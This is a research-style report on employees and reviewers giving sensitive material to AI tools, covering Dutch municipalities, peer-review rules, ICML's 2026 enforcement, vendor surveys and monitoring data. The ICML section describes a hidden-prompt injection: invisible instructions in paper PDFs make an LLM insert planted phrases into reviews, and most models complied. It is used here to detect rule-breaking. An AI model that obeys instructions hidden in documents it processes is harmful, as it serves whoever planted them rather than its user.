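Eindhoven had a particular reason to look for leaks. The AP had put the city under closer supervision in March 2023, partly because of signs that it reported data breaches late or not at all, according to *AP intensifies oversight of Eindhoven municipality* (2023). Data breaches were still one of five matters the regulator was tracking in October 2024, according to its letter to the city, *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (2024). Other Dutch cities may have had just as many leaks but less scrutiny from the regulator.

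Reporting duties skew the sample further. All three public bodies leaked information about people and notified a privacy regulator. Privacy laws generally don't require a company to report a leak of source code or a business plan that contains no personal information. Samsung's leaks became public through a magazine article. The known cases therefore can't show whether public servants leak more than engineers or bankers do.

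Some leaks are reported to a regulator without becoming well known. The AP said in *Caution* (2024), more than a year before Eindhoven's report, that it had recently received several reports of employees giving chatbots the personal data of patients, customers and others. *Misbruik van persoonsgegevens door gemeenteambtenaren* (2026), its study of municipal officials who misused personal data, found that municipalities struggled to detect such misuse and often heard about it from outsiders. The AP urged municipalities to share their experiences even if doing so hurt their reputations somewhat. The study was about deliberate misuse rather than AI, but leaks to chatbots are probably even harder to detect, since the people whose data is in a pasted file have no way of noticing.

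Surveys do not easily show how many employees submit sensitive material to AI tools. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI, but policy is lagging* (2025) reported that 55% of Dutch municipal employees use AI tools at work, based on a survey commissioned by Uniserver, a company that sells private cloud services. According to Uniserver's *Half of municipal employees use AI on their own initiative*, the respondents were 1,023 people who make decisions about IT, of whom 78 worked in government. The 55% therefore reflects what a small group of IT decision-makers reported about AI use, and it does not measure whether employees submitted sensitive material.

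## Peer reviewers who gave confidential papers to chatbots

Before a journal publishes a paper or a funder awards a grant, it usually asks other researchers in the field to judge the work. These peer reviewers must keep what they read confidential, because passing it on could help a rival. A manuscript may contain results that its authors have not yet received credit for, and a grant application describes experiments that the applicants have not yet done. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, tells its reviewers not to share or discuss submissions with anyone unless the organisers approve.

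In 2026 ICML also tested whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were using it anyway. Its reviewers are machine learning researchers, so they are experts in how AI models work.

### Funders' and publishers' rules

In April 2023 the neuroscientist Greg Siegle heard another scientist at a conference say that ChatGPT was indispensable for reviewing grant proposals for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Other listeners agreed that it saved a lot of time. *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* (Kaiser, 2023) reported that a reviewer might paste in a proposal's abstract, aims and research strategy and ask for an evaluation. Siegle found this "very scary" and wrote a letter that probably helped prompt a ban.

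On 23 June, NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques of them. NIH reasoned that a reviewer must give a tool a lot of detail to get a useful critique, and cannot be sure where that material will go or who will see it. Reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the ban. NIH may make an exception for accessibility technology if the reviewer tells it beforehand. The ban is still in force, and NIH (2026) reminded researchers of it in May.

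Other funders have different rules. The US National Science Foundation's *Notice to Research Community* prohibits reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools the agency has not approved. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), separate two principles that NIH's ban combines. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential, so they may not upload any part of one to ChatGPT. They must also understand and judge proposals themselves, so they may not ask a model on their own computer for a summary, even though doing so discloses nothing.

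Publishers also disagree. IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, did not allow AI in peer review when it published *AI and peer review 2025*. Nature's journals let reviewers put a manuscript into an AI tool if the tool is private and secure. The Association for Computing Machinery lets reviewers use AI to polish their writing but not share the paper with it. A researcher who reviews for several of them has to follow a different rule for each.

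### How ICML checked its reviewers

In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT. For 2026 it offered two policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that past reviewers were evenly split in surveys, so any single rule would alienate many of them. The conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper.

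Authors could limit their paper to reviewers under the conservative policy, as long as they accepted the same policy for their own reviewing. ICML gave the conservative policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the policy could have their own submissions rejected.

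The organisers then hid instructions in the PDFs of the submitted papers. A human reader would not see them, but an LLM processing the file would find a request to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers picked each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and searched the finished reviews for them.

They found 795 offending reviews by 506 people. That was about 1% of all reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 written under the conservative policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of ICML's 17,886 reviewers, or about 11,300 people, were under that policy, so the check caught a larger share of reviewers, roughly 4.5%, at least once. It caught 51 reviewers in more than half of their reviews.

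ICML deleted the 795 reviews. It also removed those 51 people as reviewers and deleted everything they had written. The heaviest penalty was rejecting 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. These belonged to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing because ICML requires each submission to supply one of its authors as a reviewer. The other 108 lost no paper because they were not reviewing for an active submission. The rejections also hurt co-authors, who may have known nothing about the reviews.

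To avoid false accusations, the organisers did not use general-purpose detectors of AI-written text. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instructions and was only mentioning them. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the conservative policy. They stressed that a match showed only that a reviewer had used an LLM at some point, and that they were not judging anyone's intentions or the quality of the reviews.

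### Why the count is a lower bound

The check could catch only reviewers who gave the PDF to an LLM and copied its output with both phrases intact. It missed anyone who rewrote the output, pasted in only part of the paper, or asked the LLM questions and wrote the review themselves. Reviewers could also remove the hidden text, which was publicly known about for almost the whole review period. LLMs sometimes ignored the instructions, but this explains little of the shortfall. In the organisers' tests, most models complied more than 80% of the time, and correcting for a 20% failure rate would raise the 1.5% figure only to about 1.9%.

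Kim and colleagues, who include several of the ICML organisers, looked for the missing cases in two other ways. In July 2026 they surveyed reviewers anonymously, leaving out those the check had caught. They also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, software that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. The Pangram figures below come from reviewers who had agreed to accept either policy and whom ICML then assigned to one at random.

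| Method | What it counted | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 | 2.9% of about 34,000 |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% of 732 | 91.5% of 425 |
| Pangram | Reviews not classified as human-written | 51.8% of 500 | 64.6% of 500 |

The survey figure for the conservative policy is about five times the share of reviewers caught by the hidden phrases. The survey figure covers any use, including polishing a sentence, and depends on who chose to answer. ICML's top-rated reviewers were overrepresented, but adjusting for that barely changed the result.

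Pangram's figure is even higher but harder to interpret, because the classifier makes mistakes and a permitted grammar checker might change a sentence enough to make it look machine-written. The true rate of rule-breaking is uncertain, but it was almost certainly several times the rate ICML punished.

### Did reviewers keep their promise?

Reviewers who understood LLMs well agreed not to use them, knew that their own papers were at stake, and used them anyway. Those ICML caught had apparently not read their reviews closely enough to notice two planted phrases. Many reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use under either policy blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed.

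But 77.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the conservative policy reported not using LLMs, which suggests that most people may keep a specific commitment when breaking it carries a penalty. Among all the reviewers who avoided LLMs and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy. However, reviewers may have underreported their use even though the survey was anonymous. The gap in reported use between the two policies, 22.5% versus 91.5%, also exaggerates the effect of the rule, because many people who wanted to use LLMs had chosen the permissive policy.

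The randomised comparison avoids that problem. Among reviewers who would have accepted either policy, the conservative one raised the share of reviews that Pangram classified as human-written from 35.4% to 48.2%. Pangram makes errors, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the rule clearly changed how some reviewers behaved. The experiment cannot show how much the threat of rejection contributed, because ICML could punish violations of either policy.

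Reviewers saw a reminder of their AI policy on every paper they handled. The rule for area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, was less prominent and seems to have achieved less. ICML stated on a page for area chairs that generative AI was "not permitted in any form" in their work, but in the survey, 75 of 160 area chairs (47%) said they had used an LLM for it. Kim and colleagues wrote that area chairs had received no specific guidance, which contradicts the page. If some of the conference's organisers overlooked the rule, many area chairs probably did too.

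### Breaking the rule and leaking a paper

ICML was checking whether reviewers used LLMs, not whether they leaked papers. Its permissive policy allowed reviewers to put a submission into a "privacy-compliant" tool, one that does not train on what users enter and limits how long that data is kept. A university's enterprise account could qualify, as could a personal account with training switched off or a model on the reviewer's own computer. Some papers had reviewers under each policy, so two people could upload the same paper to the same tool and only one would have broken a rule.

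What the authors had agreed to partly determines whether the upload was also a leak. For 7,041 papers, the authors insisted on the conservative policy, so any upload to an LLM went beyond the limits they had set. At the conference's average of about 3.8 reviews per paper, those papers account for only around half of the 53,000 reviews written under that policy. Most of the other reviews were of papers whose authors had been willing to allow LLMs. A reviewer who uploaded one of those papers to a privacy-compliant tool broke a promise to the conference but did not expose the paper in a way its authors had ruled out.

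The survey figure includes even milder cases. The most common use, reported by 74% of all reviewers who used LLMs, was polishing their own writing, which does not require uploading the paper. About two-thirds used an LLM to understand the paper. That probably often meant sharing some of the text, although a reviewer can ask about a mathematical concept without doing so.

Leaks could also occur under the permissive policy if a reviewer used a tool that was not privacy-compliant. The organisers admitted in their December 2025 announcement that they could not realistically enforce the privacy requirement. Of the survey answers that specified a tool's version, 16% referred to an enterprise or university licence and most of the rest to consumer versions. On a personal ChatGPT account, compliance depends on whether the reviewer has opted out of training, which the survey did not ask about.

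Confidentiality does not seem to have been these AI experts' main concern. Few of those who avoided LLMs gave it as a reason. More of them distrusted the quality of an LLM's judgement or wanted to form their own.

### Surveys of reviewers in other fields

Reviewers outside machine learning use AI too. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers used AI tools. The US standards body NISO summarized the survey in *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), which gives rates of 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Among early-career researchers, the rate was 61%. Frontiers wants publishers to embrace AI in peer review, and a high figure supports its case.

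IOP Publishing's *AI and peer review 2025 results* reported a lower rate among researchers in the physical sciences, 32% of whom said they had used AI to help with reviewing. The two surveys covered different fields, so both figures could be accurate. Both rely on self-reports, as do surveys of executives, and reviewers have some reason to keep quiet about a practice that many journals forbid.

IOP Publishing also asked what reviewers used AI for. According to UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, the most common purpose was improving grammar and flow, and only 2% had used AI to create a review for them. But 13% had used it to digest or summarise the article under review. This is the closest figure in either survey to a count of reviewers who gave manuscripts to AI tools, because a tool normally needs an unpublished article's text to summarise it. Some of those reviewers may have used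 a secure tool with the journal's permission, so the share who leaked a manuscript could be smaller.

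## What executives and security staff say they do

ICML could test its reviewers because it controlled the papers they were reading. No comparable test of executives or security staff appears to exist, so most of the evidence about their habits comes from surveys. Companies that sell security products or software paid for many of these surveys.

The surveys that compare employees by seniority mostly measure unapproved use of AI tools, which may not involve sensitive material. Other surveys cover sensitive material, but their published results rarely separate executives from everyone else.

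### UpGuard's security leaders and employees

The most direct comparison between security staff and other workers comes from UpGuard, which sells software for managing cyber risk. UpGuard (2025) reported that 90% of the security leaders and about 80% of the employees in its surveys used AI tools that their employers had not approved. The research firm Dynata surveyed 542 security leaders at companies with more than 200 employees between 18 and 31 August 2025. A separate survey, from 30 July to 11 August, reached 1,020 employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

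UpGuard's headline figure, 68%, is the share of security leaders who had made unapproved AI part of their daily work. Among chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's security, the share was 69%. The higher figure, 90%, covers any unapproved use, however rare. The 68% is better compared with the half of workers who, according to CIO Dive, said they used unapproved tools regularly. Comparing it with the employees' 80% would wrongly suggest that security leaders were more careful.

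Security leaders' rates were about 10 points higher than employees' for any use and 18 points higher for regular use. Samples of this size would rarely produce such gaps by chance, but the two groups also came from different sets of countries. The security leaders worked in the United States, Canada, India, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Malaysia, while the employees worked in the United States and the United Kingdom.

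AI use varies a lot between countries. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-2026* (2025), a survey of 7,000 adults by a security software company and a non-profit, found that 87% of participants in India used AI, while about half of those in the UK did not. UpGuard's survey included Indians only among the security leaders and Britons only among the employees, which could account for much of the 10-point gap. Both groups included Americans, so comparing only them would avoid this problem, but UpGuard's press release does not include that comparison.

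Security leaders also have a professional reason to use tools their company has not approved, since someone has to test a tool before deciding whether to allow it. A CISO who spends an afternoon testing a new chatbot with invented data could truthfully report unapproved use. This matters less for the 68%, because few people test tools every day.

UpGuard's claim that training increases unapproved AI use is even weaker. In the survey, people who said they understood AI security requirements were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly. UpGuard called this a positive correlation in its report, as quoted by CIO Dive, but in the press release its head of research, Greg Pollock, said that training and literacy do not curb unapproved use and that "in fact, it increases it". Each employee answered once, so the survey cannot be used to compare anyone's behavior before and after training. It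 is equally possible that people who already use AI heavily seek out training.

UpGuard also argued that blocking AI tools cannot solve the problem because 41% of employees find a way around the block. Even if that figure is accurate, most employees did not report doing so.

### A much lower figure for security professionals

Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, surveyed 500 cybersecurity professionals. SC UK's *Shadow AI Looms Over Businesses, Cyber Practitioners Common Users* reported that 86% used AI and that 24% did so through personal accounts or unapproved browser extensions. If the 24% refers only to those who used AI, it is about 21% of all respondents.

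Mindgard and UpGuard both asked security people about unapproved AI, and one result is almost four times the other. Part of the difference probably comes from what they counted. UpGuard counted any unapproved tool, but Mindgard counted only two specific routes, so its figure could miss a free chatbot that needs no login or a tool that a team bought without asking. Mindgard also surveyed security professionals in general, whereas UpGuard surveyed leaders.

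Of the two numbers, Mindgard's is closer to measuring the risk of a leak, because material entered into a personal account is outside the employer's contract, but it does not show what people typed into those accounts.

### Executives and the staff below them

The research firm Censuswide surveyed 2,001 employees in the UK and the US from 19 to 24 March 2026 for TrustedTech, a reseller of Microsoft's cloud services. According to TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 31% of the employees below them. Among chief executives and other top officers, the figure was 73%.

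This is a better comparison than UpGuard's because everyone answered the same survey in the same week and in the same two countries. The overall figure of 48% is exactly halfway between 65% and 31%, which implies that decision-makers made up half the sample, but they are a much smaller part of most workforces. In a company where one person in five was a decision-maker, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 38%.

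TrustedTech's figures don't fully support its statement that unapproved use rises "almost perfectly" with seniority. The rate was 36% among entry-level employees but averaged 31% among everyone below decision-maker level, so at least one rank between those two levels must have had a lower rate than entry-level employees.

The decision-makers did not seem unaware of the issue. Some 56% were worried about unapproved AI in their organisation, compared with 31% of those below them, and 42% thought their employer monitored their use of AI, compared with 23% of junior staff. The reasons they gave for using unapproved tools were fairly evenly spread:

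| Decision-makers' reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Limited access to approved tools | 29% |
| Unapproved tools are more efficient | 28% |
| The organisation would see how often they use AI, which could affect their career | 24% |
| Using AI more could raise doubts about their abilities | 23% |
| Their manager might monitor them | 23% |

TrustedTech concluded that executives who fear surveillance put their most sensitive work, such as draft board papers and research on acquisitions, through consumer tools. Respondents did report fear of surveillance, although no more than about a quarter gave any one reason of that kind. TrustedTech's published results include no figures for what executives pasted in, so the claim about sensitive work is an inference. It also suits TrustedTech's business, which includes helping customers set up Microsoft Copilot.

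Cybernews, a technology news site, found an even larger gap between ranks in its 2025 survey of more than 1,000 US employees. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that 59% of all respondents used AI tools their company had not formally approved, compared with 93% of executives and senior managers. The article does not give the number of executives. If the group was small, the 93% could be much less precise than the 59%.

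Many of these people were not breaking a rule. Only 10% of all employees in the Cybernews survey said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI. Another 23% said it had no official policy, 16% did not know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged using unapproved AI. A tool can lack approval because the company has no process for approving tools. Executives may also have the authority to choose their own software, in which case "unapproved" means only that they did not ask the IT department.

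UpGuard said that use of unapproved tools increases with managerial authority and that senior leaders are 50% more likely to engage in it. CIO Dive, covering the same report, said that middle managers and low-level employees were the most likely to have used unapproved tools at all, while executives were the most likely to use them regularly. The two accounts are consistent if UpGuard was referring to regular use. In that case, executives were no more likely than others to have tried an unapproved tool, but those who had were more likely to use one regularly.

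### Executives' confidence and workers' answers

In March 2026 the research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers in seven countries for Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions. The executives were chief officers and vice presidents with authority over IT, security, data or engineering. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reported that 90% of them were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools people used, and 95% were confident that employees used AI responsibly.

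Apprize360 asked the workers whether they had ever used an AI tool at work that IT or security staff had not expressly approved. 52% said yes, and 24% said they did so regularly. All the workers surveyed had worked with AI in the previous three months, so the 52% is a share of AI users, not of all office workers.

Okta presents the contrast as evidence that executives are overconfident. The survey cannot show that any particular executive was wrong, because Okta does not report that the executives and workers came from the same companies. An executive can also be confident in their visibility into AI use without believing that unapproved use is rare. If monitoring software lists every visit to ChatGPT, an executive could have good reason to be confident even while knowing that half the staff use it.

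The belief that employees use AI responsibly is harder to defend. In the past six months, 36% of all the workers had given an AI tool human resources information, 29% had shared confidential company documents, and 16% had shared logins or passwords. Sharing a contract with an approved tool can be responsible, but there seem to be few good reasons to give a chatbot a password. Of the executives, 58% said their organisation had had an AI-related security incident or close call within a year, and some of them were evidently still confident about their employees.

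Executives were also more likely than workers to call their organisation's AI policies very clear (65% compared with 43%). An executive who helped write a policy is likely to find it clearer than someone who has to search for it on an internal website.

Okta's published results cover the executives' opinions and the workers' behaviour, but not how many of the executives had used unapproved tools themselves.

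### Surveys that ask about sensitive material

CybSafe and its US non-profit partner, the National Cybersecurity Alliance, come closest to counting submissions over several years. In 2025 they asked workers, "Have you ever shared sensitive work information with AI tools without your employer's knowledge?" Respondents had to decide for themselves what was sensitive. The question covers material pasted into an approved tool if the employer did not know, but excludes anything a manager knew about.

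The 2024 result comes from SoS-VO's *38% of AI-Using Employees Admit to Sending Sensitive Work Data*, a summary on a website for security researchers. The newest result is in the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report*, published in October 2026.

| Edition | People surveyed | Shared sensitive material without the employer's knowledge |
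|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than 7,000 | 38% of employees who use AI for work |
| 2025 | 7,000 | 43% of 2,521 workers |
| 2026 | 5,000 | 32% of people who use AI at work |

CybSafe describes the 43% as a share of workers, but the group of 2,521 most likely includes only workers who use AI, since a sample of 7,000 adults would probably contain more employed people than that. The introduction to the same report overstates the result further by describing "half of employees feeding sensitive data into unsanctioned tools", although the question did not ask whether the tools were unsanctioned.

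The fall to 32% may not mean that anyone became more careful. If the 2026 edition also asked whether people had ever shared such information, anyone who said yes in 2025 should still say yes. The fall would then have to come from different people answering, or from people forgetting or changing their minds about what counts.

The respondents changed between editions. The 2025 edition covered the US, the UK, Germany, Australia, India, Brazil and Mexico. The 2026 edition dropped Germany, Australia and Mexico and added Singapore. India had the highest rate mentioned in the 2025 report, at 55%, and probably made up a larger share of the smaller 2026 sample, which should have raised the 2026 figure.

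New users could have lowered the figure, since the share of participants who used AI rose from 65% to 80%. If the newcomers had never shared anything sensitive and everyone else had behaved as before, the figure would have fallen from 43% to about 35%. This is only a rough illustration because the usage percentages include people who use AI at home. Employers may also have bought more company accounts, so that they knew about some sharing that would otherwise have been secret.

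In 2025, nearly half of Generation Z and millennial employees admitted to sharing sensitive information, compared with 43% of employees overall. The published summaries do not break the answers down by seniority. In the 2026 edition, 43% of people who used AI at work said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. Some of them may have given a chatbot restricted material without realising it was restricted, and would therefore have said they had not shared any.

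Other surveys give higher numbers because they cover a narrower group or a broader act. In the Cybernews survey, 59% of respondents used unapproved tools, and three-quarters of those users had shared possibly sensitive information with the tools. That is about 44% of all respondents. "Possibly sensitive" is also a broad category. Of the employees who used unapproved tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported it, so many were probably not acting secretly.

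In Okta's survey, 39% of workers who used unapproved tools had shared confidential company documents with AI, compared with 29% of all workers. These figures imply a rate of about 18% among those who had used only approved tools. But Okta asked about sharing with any AI tool, so the 39% would include a worwho tried an unapproved writing assistant once but gave confidential documents only to the company's Copilot. The gap may exist only because heavy AI users use more tools and share more documents.

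Some surveys measure what people have noticed at work, which is weak evidence of how many individuals share sensitive data with AI tools. One careless colleague in an office of 100 could lead all the others to report that it happens. UpGuard found that 70% of employees knew of sensitive data being shared with AI tools at their workplace, and 23% of CISOs knew of passwords being shared at their company. In Mindgard's survey, around 30% of security professionals said people in their organisation were putting internal documents and emails into AI tools, and a similar share said the same of customer data or confidential business data. Another 12% did not know what data was going in.

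McCague (2026), in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*, reported a survey for BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving company devices. The title more naturally means that the exposure happened somewhere in the leaders' organisations than that they leaked data themselves. On that reading, 47% is the share of organisations with a known exposure, as reported by one person in each.

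### Interviews at 27 Australian infrastructure operators

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations that run communications, energy, or water and sewerage services. They used interviews to get detail that a tick-box survey leaves out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work, so this evidence does not come from a company selling a remedy.

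The interviews took place on Microsoft Teams between December 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Eighteen of the 32 participants were executives or senior managers, and half of the others led digital, data or AI work. Only one had a job classed as security and risk. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and did not pay them. Three researchers analysed the first six interviews together to agree on how to label themes, then divided up the rest.

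Participants described what happened across their organisations, so the findings are mostly leaders' beliefs about other people. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not report how many interviews supported each theme because their sample was not representative. One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used unapproved AI. This is similar to UpGuard's figure, but one person's estimate cannot confirm it.

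People at 26 of the 27 organisations said unapproved AI use was common. They described it among office workers, operational staff, developers and managers. One participant admitted to using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report. Some staff took executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before any rules existed.

Several participants mentioned administrators, whose privileged access lets them change systems and install software that ordinary employees cannot. One said such people "can install anything", and another described them deploying tools without seeking approval. A block on installing new software may therefore not stop them. They are also likely to handle passwords and network details that would help an attacker, although the interviews do not establish that any of them gave such material to a chatbot.

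Unapproved use often continued after the employer supplied an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. In some organisations, people had started using ChatGPT before there was a policy and kept using it. Others went back to public tools when the approved one lacked a feature or was hard to get. Participants still thought approved tools reduced the risk. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues cite a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG as part of the evidence that most employees use generative AI for work, often through public tools or ones they obtained themselves.

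Most of the incidents participants described were uploads to tools such as ChatGPT. The material included engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys. One organisation found "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT when it examined its logs. Another had a privacy breach after someone shared programming material containing personal information. A third recorded more than 1,300 alerts from its data-loss prevention software in a month, though not every alert is a leak.

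No participant described a major incident, and several played down the ones they had seen. One called them "real benign stuff". Another was reassured that no customer data was involved, but admitted that the organisation would rather have kept the information out of an outside tool. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reasonably object that an infrastructure operator shouldn't judge a leak by whether it includes customer data. A drawing of a pumping station contains no personal information, but it could be more useful to a saboteur than a list of customers' names. However, the study did not find that anyone had misused the uploaded material.

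Only one organisation reported seeing no unapproved use. Its representative credited early and comprehensive blocking, which began soon after ChatGPT became popular. This is a single case, and the organisation could have seen nothing because its staff had moved to personal phones, as participants elsewhere feared. But the explanation deserves some weight, because most of the other organisations acted only after the habit had formed. The case also complicates Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' finding that outdated internal systems drive unapproved use, because their example, databases dating from the 1980s, comes from this same organisation.

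Leaders can overlook quite elaborate projects. One participant described staff setting up their own AI systems to search internal documents, which management discovered only when the staff wanted to share them. Participants said they had seen no unapproved AI agents, and one of the others insisted that nobody was building them "in the dark". But an employee who had built an agent and kept quiet about it would have been as hard to find as the staff with the search systems.

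### What self-report can show about rank

Of these surveys, TrustedTech's provides the best evidence that executives use unapproved AI more than their staff do. Its 34-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance. However, executives and junior staff could give different answers even if they were about equally willing to break a rule.

Decision-makers and junior staff may differ in how well they know what their employer has approved. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reported that about 14% of TrustedTech's respondents used AI at work without knowing whether their employer allowed the tools. Half the sample ranked below decision-makers, so if all the unsure respondents were junior, they would make up 28% of that group. If TrustedTech did not already count them as unapproved users, and all their tools were unapproved, the junior group's rate of unapproved use would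 rise from 31% to 59%, close to the decision-makers' 65%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because executives can be just as unsure and some of the tools were presumably approved.

They may also use AI to different degrees, and people who never use AI can't use unapproved tools. But Help Net Security noted that fewer than 14% of TrustedTech's respondents never used AI at work. Even if all of them were in the junior group, at least 72% of that group used AI, and the 31% would become at most 43% of its AI users, which would still leave a substantial gap.

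How often people use AI could still matter. Someone who uses a chatbot 20 times a day will run into the limits of the approved one more often than someone who tries it once a month. Nearly 78% of decision-makers felt confident using AI in their role, compared with 43% of the staff below them, which suggests that the decision-makers also used it more. A survey comparing executives and junior staff who use AI equally often would better separate the effect of seniority from that of frequent use.

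Differences in candour between decision-makers and junior employees are the hardest to measure. In TrustedTech's survey, 37% of decision-makers said they would keep using AI even if their workplace banned it and they faced disciplinary action, compared with 19% of junior employees. Junior employees may be more obedient. They may also be less willing to admit to defiance, even in an anonymous survey, because they have more to lose. Among decision-makers, 51% thought their workplace celebrated and encouraged AI, compared with a quarter of junior employees, so executives may be more comfortable admitting that they would defy a ban, or even proud to say so.

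Workers tell survey companies things they hide from their bosses. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers in one survey admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Surveys can therefore uncover much concealed use, but nobody knows how much remains hidden or whether executives hide more than their staff. Executives have their own reasons to keep quiet, including the fear that colleagues will doubt their abilities.

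Four surveys with different methods found that many executives or security staff use unapproved AI tools, and even the lowest figure is more than one in five. The evidence that high rank itself makes people more likely to use these tools is weaker. The evidence that executives leak more than junior staff is weaker still, because none of the published results gives, for both groups, the share who put sensitive material into a tool that was not allowed to have it.

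CybSafe found that younger workers share more, which might suggest that executives share less, since they tend to be older. TechRadar's *New study finds bosses are far more comfortable sharing work documents with AI*, from August 2026, supports the opposite view. But being comfortable with sharing documents doesn't show that an executive has shared any, and one who has may have used a company account with full permission.

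## What monitoring software records

Monitoring software records pastes and uploads as they happen, so unlike surveys, it doesn't depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Five security companies have published figures from the records their products collect. Their figures for the share of AI use that involves sensitive material range from under 3% to almost 40%, largely because the companies count different things in different places.

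### Browser, device and network

Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) draws on a browser tool that recorded 22,458,240 prompts and file uploads at organisations in the US and the UK. LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) also uses data from the browser, and is the source of the figures Akamai republished in August. A browser extension can often tell whether the user has signed in with a work account or a personal one, but it can't read what people type into a desktop or mobile app. Harmonic Security's *GenAI Data Exposure* (2025) acknowledges this gap and notes that browser monitoring also misses text that software sends directly to a model through an API.

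Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies. Cyberhaven has a browser extension, but it also tracks AI programs that run on the device outside the browser, including coding assistants.

The other two companies monitor network traffic. The 2026 edition of Netskope's Cloud and Threat Report and Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) both use traffic that customers route through the companies' cloud services for inspection. This can include traffic from desktop programs as well as websites, but only if it is routed this way.

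Results can depend heavily on where the monitoring software collects its data. In Harmonic Security's browser data, coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor account for 0.5% of the sensitive material. On Zscaler's list of the ten AI applications with the most violations of data-loss prevention rules, two coding assistants, Codeium and GitHub Copilot, account for 38% of the violations. Developers mostly use these assistants inside a code editor, where a browser extension can't record them, so browser data alone would make coding assistants seem unimportant. The two companies also apply different rules, so the collection point may not explain the whole gap.

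Personal devices are the largest gap in these datasets. Uploads from an employee's own phone normally don't appear in any of them, though use of a personal account on a monitored work laptop does. The published figures on personal accounts therefore cover only monitored machines, and the true share of work that goes through such accounts is probably higher. The gap can also distort trends. If an employer blocks ChatGPT and half its staff switch to using it on their phones, the records will show a sharp improvement even though those staff still use it.

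All the data comes from organisations that bought monitoring software. Harmonic Security notes that its customers may be more aware of security than most. They may also have bought the software because they have more secrets to lose, so an average company's rate could be higher or lower.

### Why the sensitive share ranges from 2.6% to 39.7%

| Company | What it counted | Sensitive share |
|---|---|---|
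| Cyberhaven | Interactions, including prompts and pastes | 39.7% |
| LayerX | Conversations | 6.48% |
| Harmonic Security | Instances of sensitive data per 100 prompts and uploads | 2.6 |

Much of the difference comes from who decides what is sensitive. Cyberhaven counts whatever its customers' rules mark as sensitive. It excludes customers that mark everything, but would still include one that marks nearly everything. If a company labels its whole sales database sensitive, an employee who pastes in one harmless product description from it adds to the 39.7%. The figure is a fair measure of how often people submit material that their employer has chosen to protect, but a weaker one of how damaging that material would be if it leaked.

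LayerX and Harmonic Security each use their own categories, such as personal data or source code. Neither publishes a test of how often its software misses sensitive text or flags harmless text. Because so few prompts are flagged, even a low rate of false alarms would matter. If 2.6% of prompts are flagged and the software wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 100, more than a third of the flags are mistakes.

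The rate also depends on the unit counted. A LayerX conversation contains about five prompts on average and counts as sensitive if sensitive data appears anywhere in it. If each sensitive conversation had only one sensitive prompt, the rate would be about 1.3 per 100 prompts, half of Harmonic's figure instead of more than double it. LayerX's earlier *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report* counted pastes and found that employees made an average of 14 a day through non-corporate accounts, at least three of which (about a fifth) contained sensitive data. People tend to paste existing material and type new questions, so a count of pastes should give a higher rate than a count of conversations.

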